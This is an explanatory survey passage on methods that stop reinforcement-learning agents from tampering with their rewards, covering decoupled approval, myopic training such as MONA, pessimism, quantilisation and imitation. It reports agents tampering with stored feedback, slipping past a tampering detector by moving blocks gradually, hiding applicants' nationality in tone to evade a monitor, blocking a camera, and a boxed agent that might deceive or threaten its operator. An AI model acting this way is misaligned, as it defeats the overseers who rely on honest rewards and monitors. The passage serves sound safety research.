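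A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short sequences of behaviour and ask which is better. The method assumes that people judge each sequence by its total reward, but they may also consider what the sequence leads to. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps and take full account of the future, the method learns each state's long-term value and treats it as immediate reward.

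Their main example shows how much damage this can do. An agent waits in a common state for 15 steps on average, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a reward of 20 before returning to the common state. The cycle takes 17 steps and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. If the learned reward function gives the intermediate state a reward of 2 because it leads to the goal, staying there appears to earn 2 per step, while completing the cycle appears to earn only 22/17, or about 1.3. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst average possible.

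The theorem about severe harm covers only this small environment. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the error is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice, but they expect similar failures wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

The same mistake could again turn a signal into the goal. People prefer good blood test results to bad ones because of what the results indicate about the patient. An agent that assumed people want good results for their own sake would aim for those results, and could get them by altering the sample.

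### Asking about actions the agent did not take

With decoupled approval, the agent doesn't have to infer a hidden goal. A supervisor rates proposed actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent learns to choose highly rated ones. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other.

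Suppose the supervisor rates useful work at 1 and tampering at 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken sees a rating of 10 for tampering and 1 for work, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, let $p$ be the probability that the agent tampers. The average ratings it sees are then

$$\text{work: } 1+10p \qquad\qquad \text{tampering: } 10p.$$

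The false bonus raises both by the same amount, so work always stays ahead by 1.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, where the agent collects apples and its feedback is stored in movable blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
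| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy updates, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy updates, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had caught nearly all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent trained with the penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

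The calculation above assumes that tampering changes all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. An action might raise only the ratings of questions about itself, for instance by persuading the supervisor that this kind of persuasion is a good idea. The supervisor must also judge actions whose results nobody will see. In the experiments, a network trained on the true rewards acted as the supervisor and rated about 100 million steps, far more than people could. The agent also gives up any strategy whose merits the supervisor doesn't recognise.

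Most of the fall in tampering came when the researchers replaced long-term reward with approval of single actions, before they added decoupling. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered with the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for the blocks.

### Shorter planning horizons

An agent that maximises only near-term reward has little to gain from a slow takeover. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a boxed agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies and assigns rewards. The agent maximises reward only for the current episode, which ends as soon as anyone opens the door, so any influence on the outside world comes too late to raise that reward.

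This setup has a loophole if the agent believes that its reward is the number stored in the computer, because it could trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes that number. Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising models that need a lot of memory to predict events during an episode. They assume that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more memory than modelling the room alone. If that assumption holds, a severe enough penalty makes it almost certain that the agent eventually stops planning to affect the outside world to gain reward. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place.

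Their guarantee about ambition applies only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The design also rules out direct action in the world and any project that cannot produce reward within an episode. Cohen and colleagues add that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct, and that it could threaten the operator to get a higher reward. They consider deception manageable because the operator can ask for the best argument against a proposal in the next episode. They also think a threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could prevent the agent from carrying it out by doing nothing outside.

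Google DeepMind researchers brought short horizons to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise

$$r^{\text{now}}_t + r^{\text{approval}}_t$$

at each step, where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent can learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer expects to help. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also reinforce a step because it led to high rewards later, even if no one understood why.

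Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Its first reward was for valid, correct tests, and its second for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and did better on the hidden tests. Each method had ten training runs.
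- **Judging loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone. It credited a Welsh applicant with "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and warned that an English applicant with identical finances had "very little disposable income". MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The average penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods.
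- **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a grid earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and each step cost 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in, so an agent that blocked its view could score twice. That is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. A fully short-sighted agent with accurate approval pushed in one block and stopped, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

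In the loan experiment, the researchers changed only the nationality. This sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but hardly affected MONA's, so the ordinary model was basing its decisions on nationality. The monitor itself mattered little, since in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and it still conveyed nationality only through tone.

The benefit depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned. The overseer has to judge whether each step looks sensible without knowing how it turned out. This means giving up good strategies that nobody foresees, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a mistake.

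MONA also doesn't prevent one-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still write the expected answers into its program. Farquhar and colleagues add that removing the incentive for multi-step exploits doesn't guarantee that a model won't attempt them. They cite Richard Ngo's objection that a system trained one step at a time may still learn to plan for itself.

### Pessimism about untried plans

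A pessimistic agent can plan far ahead, but it judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible. With 100 steps left, Cohen's agent tests the camera if it gives the proximal model a probability above about 1.5%. For a pessimistic agent in the same position, leaving the camera alone gives a total reward of 60, while testing it gives 59.4 if the distal model is right. The agent therefore leaves the camera alone however probable it thinks the proximal model is, as long as it still considers the distal model plausible.

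This caution can last as long as the box and the camera show the same number, but a few accidental misreadings could make the distal model implausible. The agent then needs some other reason for caution, such as the possibility of a very large loss, which Ebtekar and Cohen's version of AIXI never rules out.

The caution that keeps the agent from tampering also keeps it from trying new medical treatments, unless a trusted mentor tries them first. The designers have to make the imagined loss large enough, because an agent whose ordinary work goes badly has more to gain from tampering and will accept more risk.

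### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from its best options instead of always taking the best one. Everitt and colleagues applied it to corrupted rewards. Their simplest agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one of them is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that maximises observed reward may spend all its time in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.968 chooses among about 32 states, so it has only about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. Its average true reward is at least

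$$0.968\times\left(1-\tfrac{1}{32}\right)\approx 0.94.$$

If a fraction $f$ of the states is corrupt, the best threshold limits the regret per step to $1-(1-\sqrt{f})^2$. This limit is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, but 0.53 when 10% are.

The agent deliberately settles for good results instead of the best ones. The guarantee holds only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones and the agent can never get stuck. The agent visits every state before choosing, so it would try the delusion box at least once, which is acceptable only if it can leave again.

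Choosing among plans is harder than choosing among states. If thousands of routes lead to the same faulty sensor, most of the highest-scoring plans may end there, and picking one of them at random offers no protection. Everitt and colleagues therefore developed a version that samples plans according to how many different states their reward comes from. They call it impractical because it must first evaluate every possible fixed policy.

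### Imitation

An agent that copies a demonstrator doesn't need a reward. It learns to make the demonstrator's actions more probable in each situation, so training doesn't favor a new way to raise a score unless the demonstrator would use it. In Uesato and colleagues' apple task, two kinds of imitator tampered in 8% of episodes and had a mean return of 14.0. These results were close to those of the agent trained on secure rewards, which tampered in 6% of episodes and had a mean return of 14.8.

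However, the imitators also had secure feedback. They performed significantly worse when movable blocks stored the demonstrator's actions, and the researchers attribute this largely to the design of the blocks. Standard imitation also treats every mismatch with the demonstrator as equally serious, whether the step is trivial or decisive.

The main drawback is that the agent can no longer do much better than the demonstrator. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA limits the agent less, because people can recognise a good step that they would not have thought of themselves.

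Uesato and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can influence the person it learns from. If training scores the agent on how well it predicts that person over a long period, the agent can improve its score by making the person more predictable.
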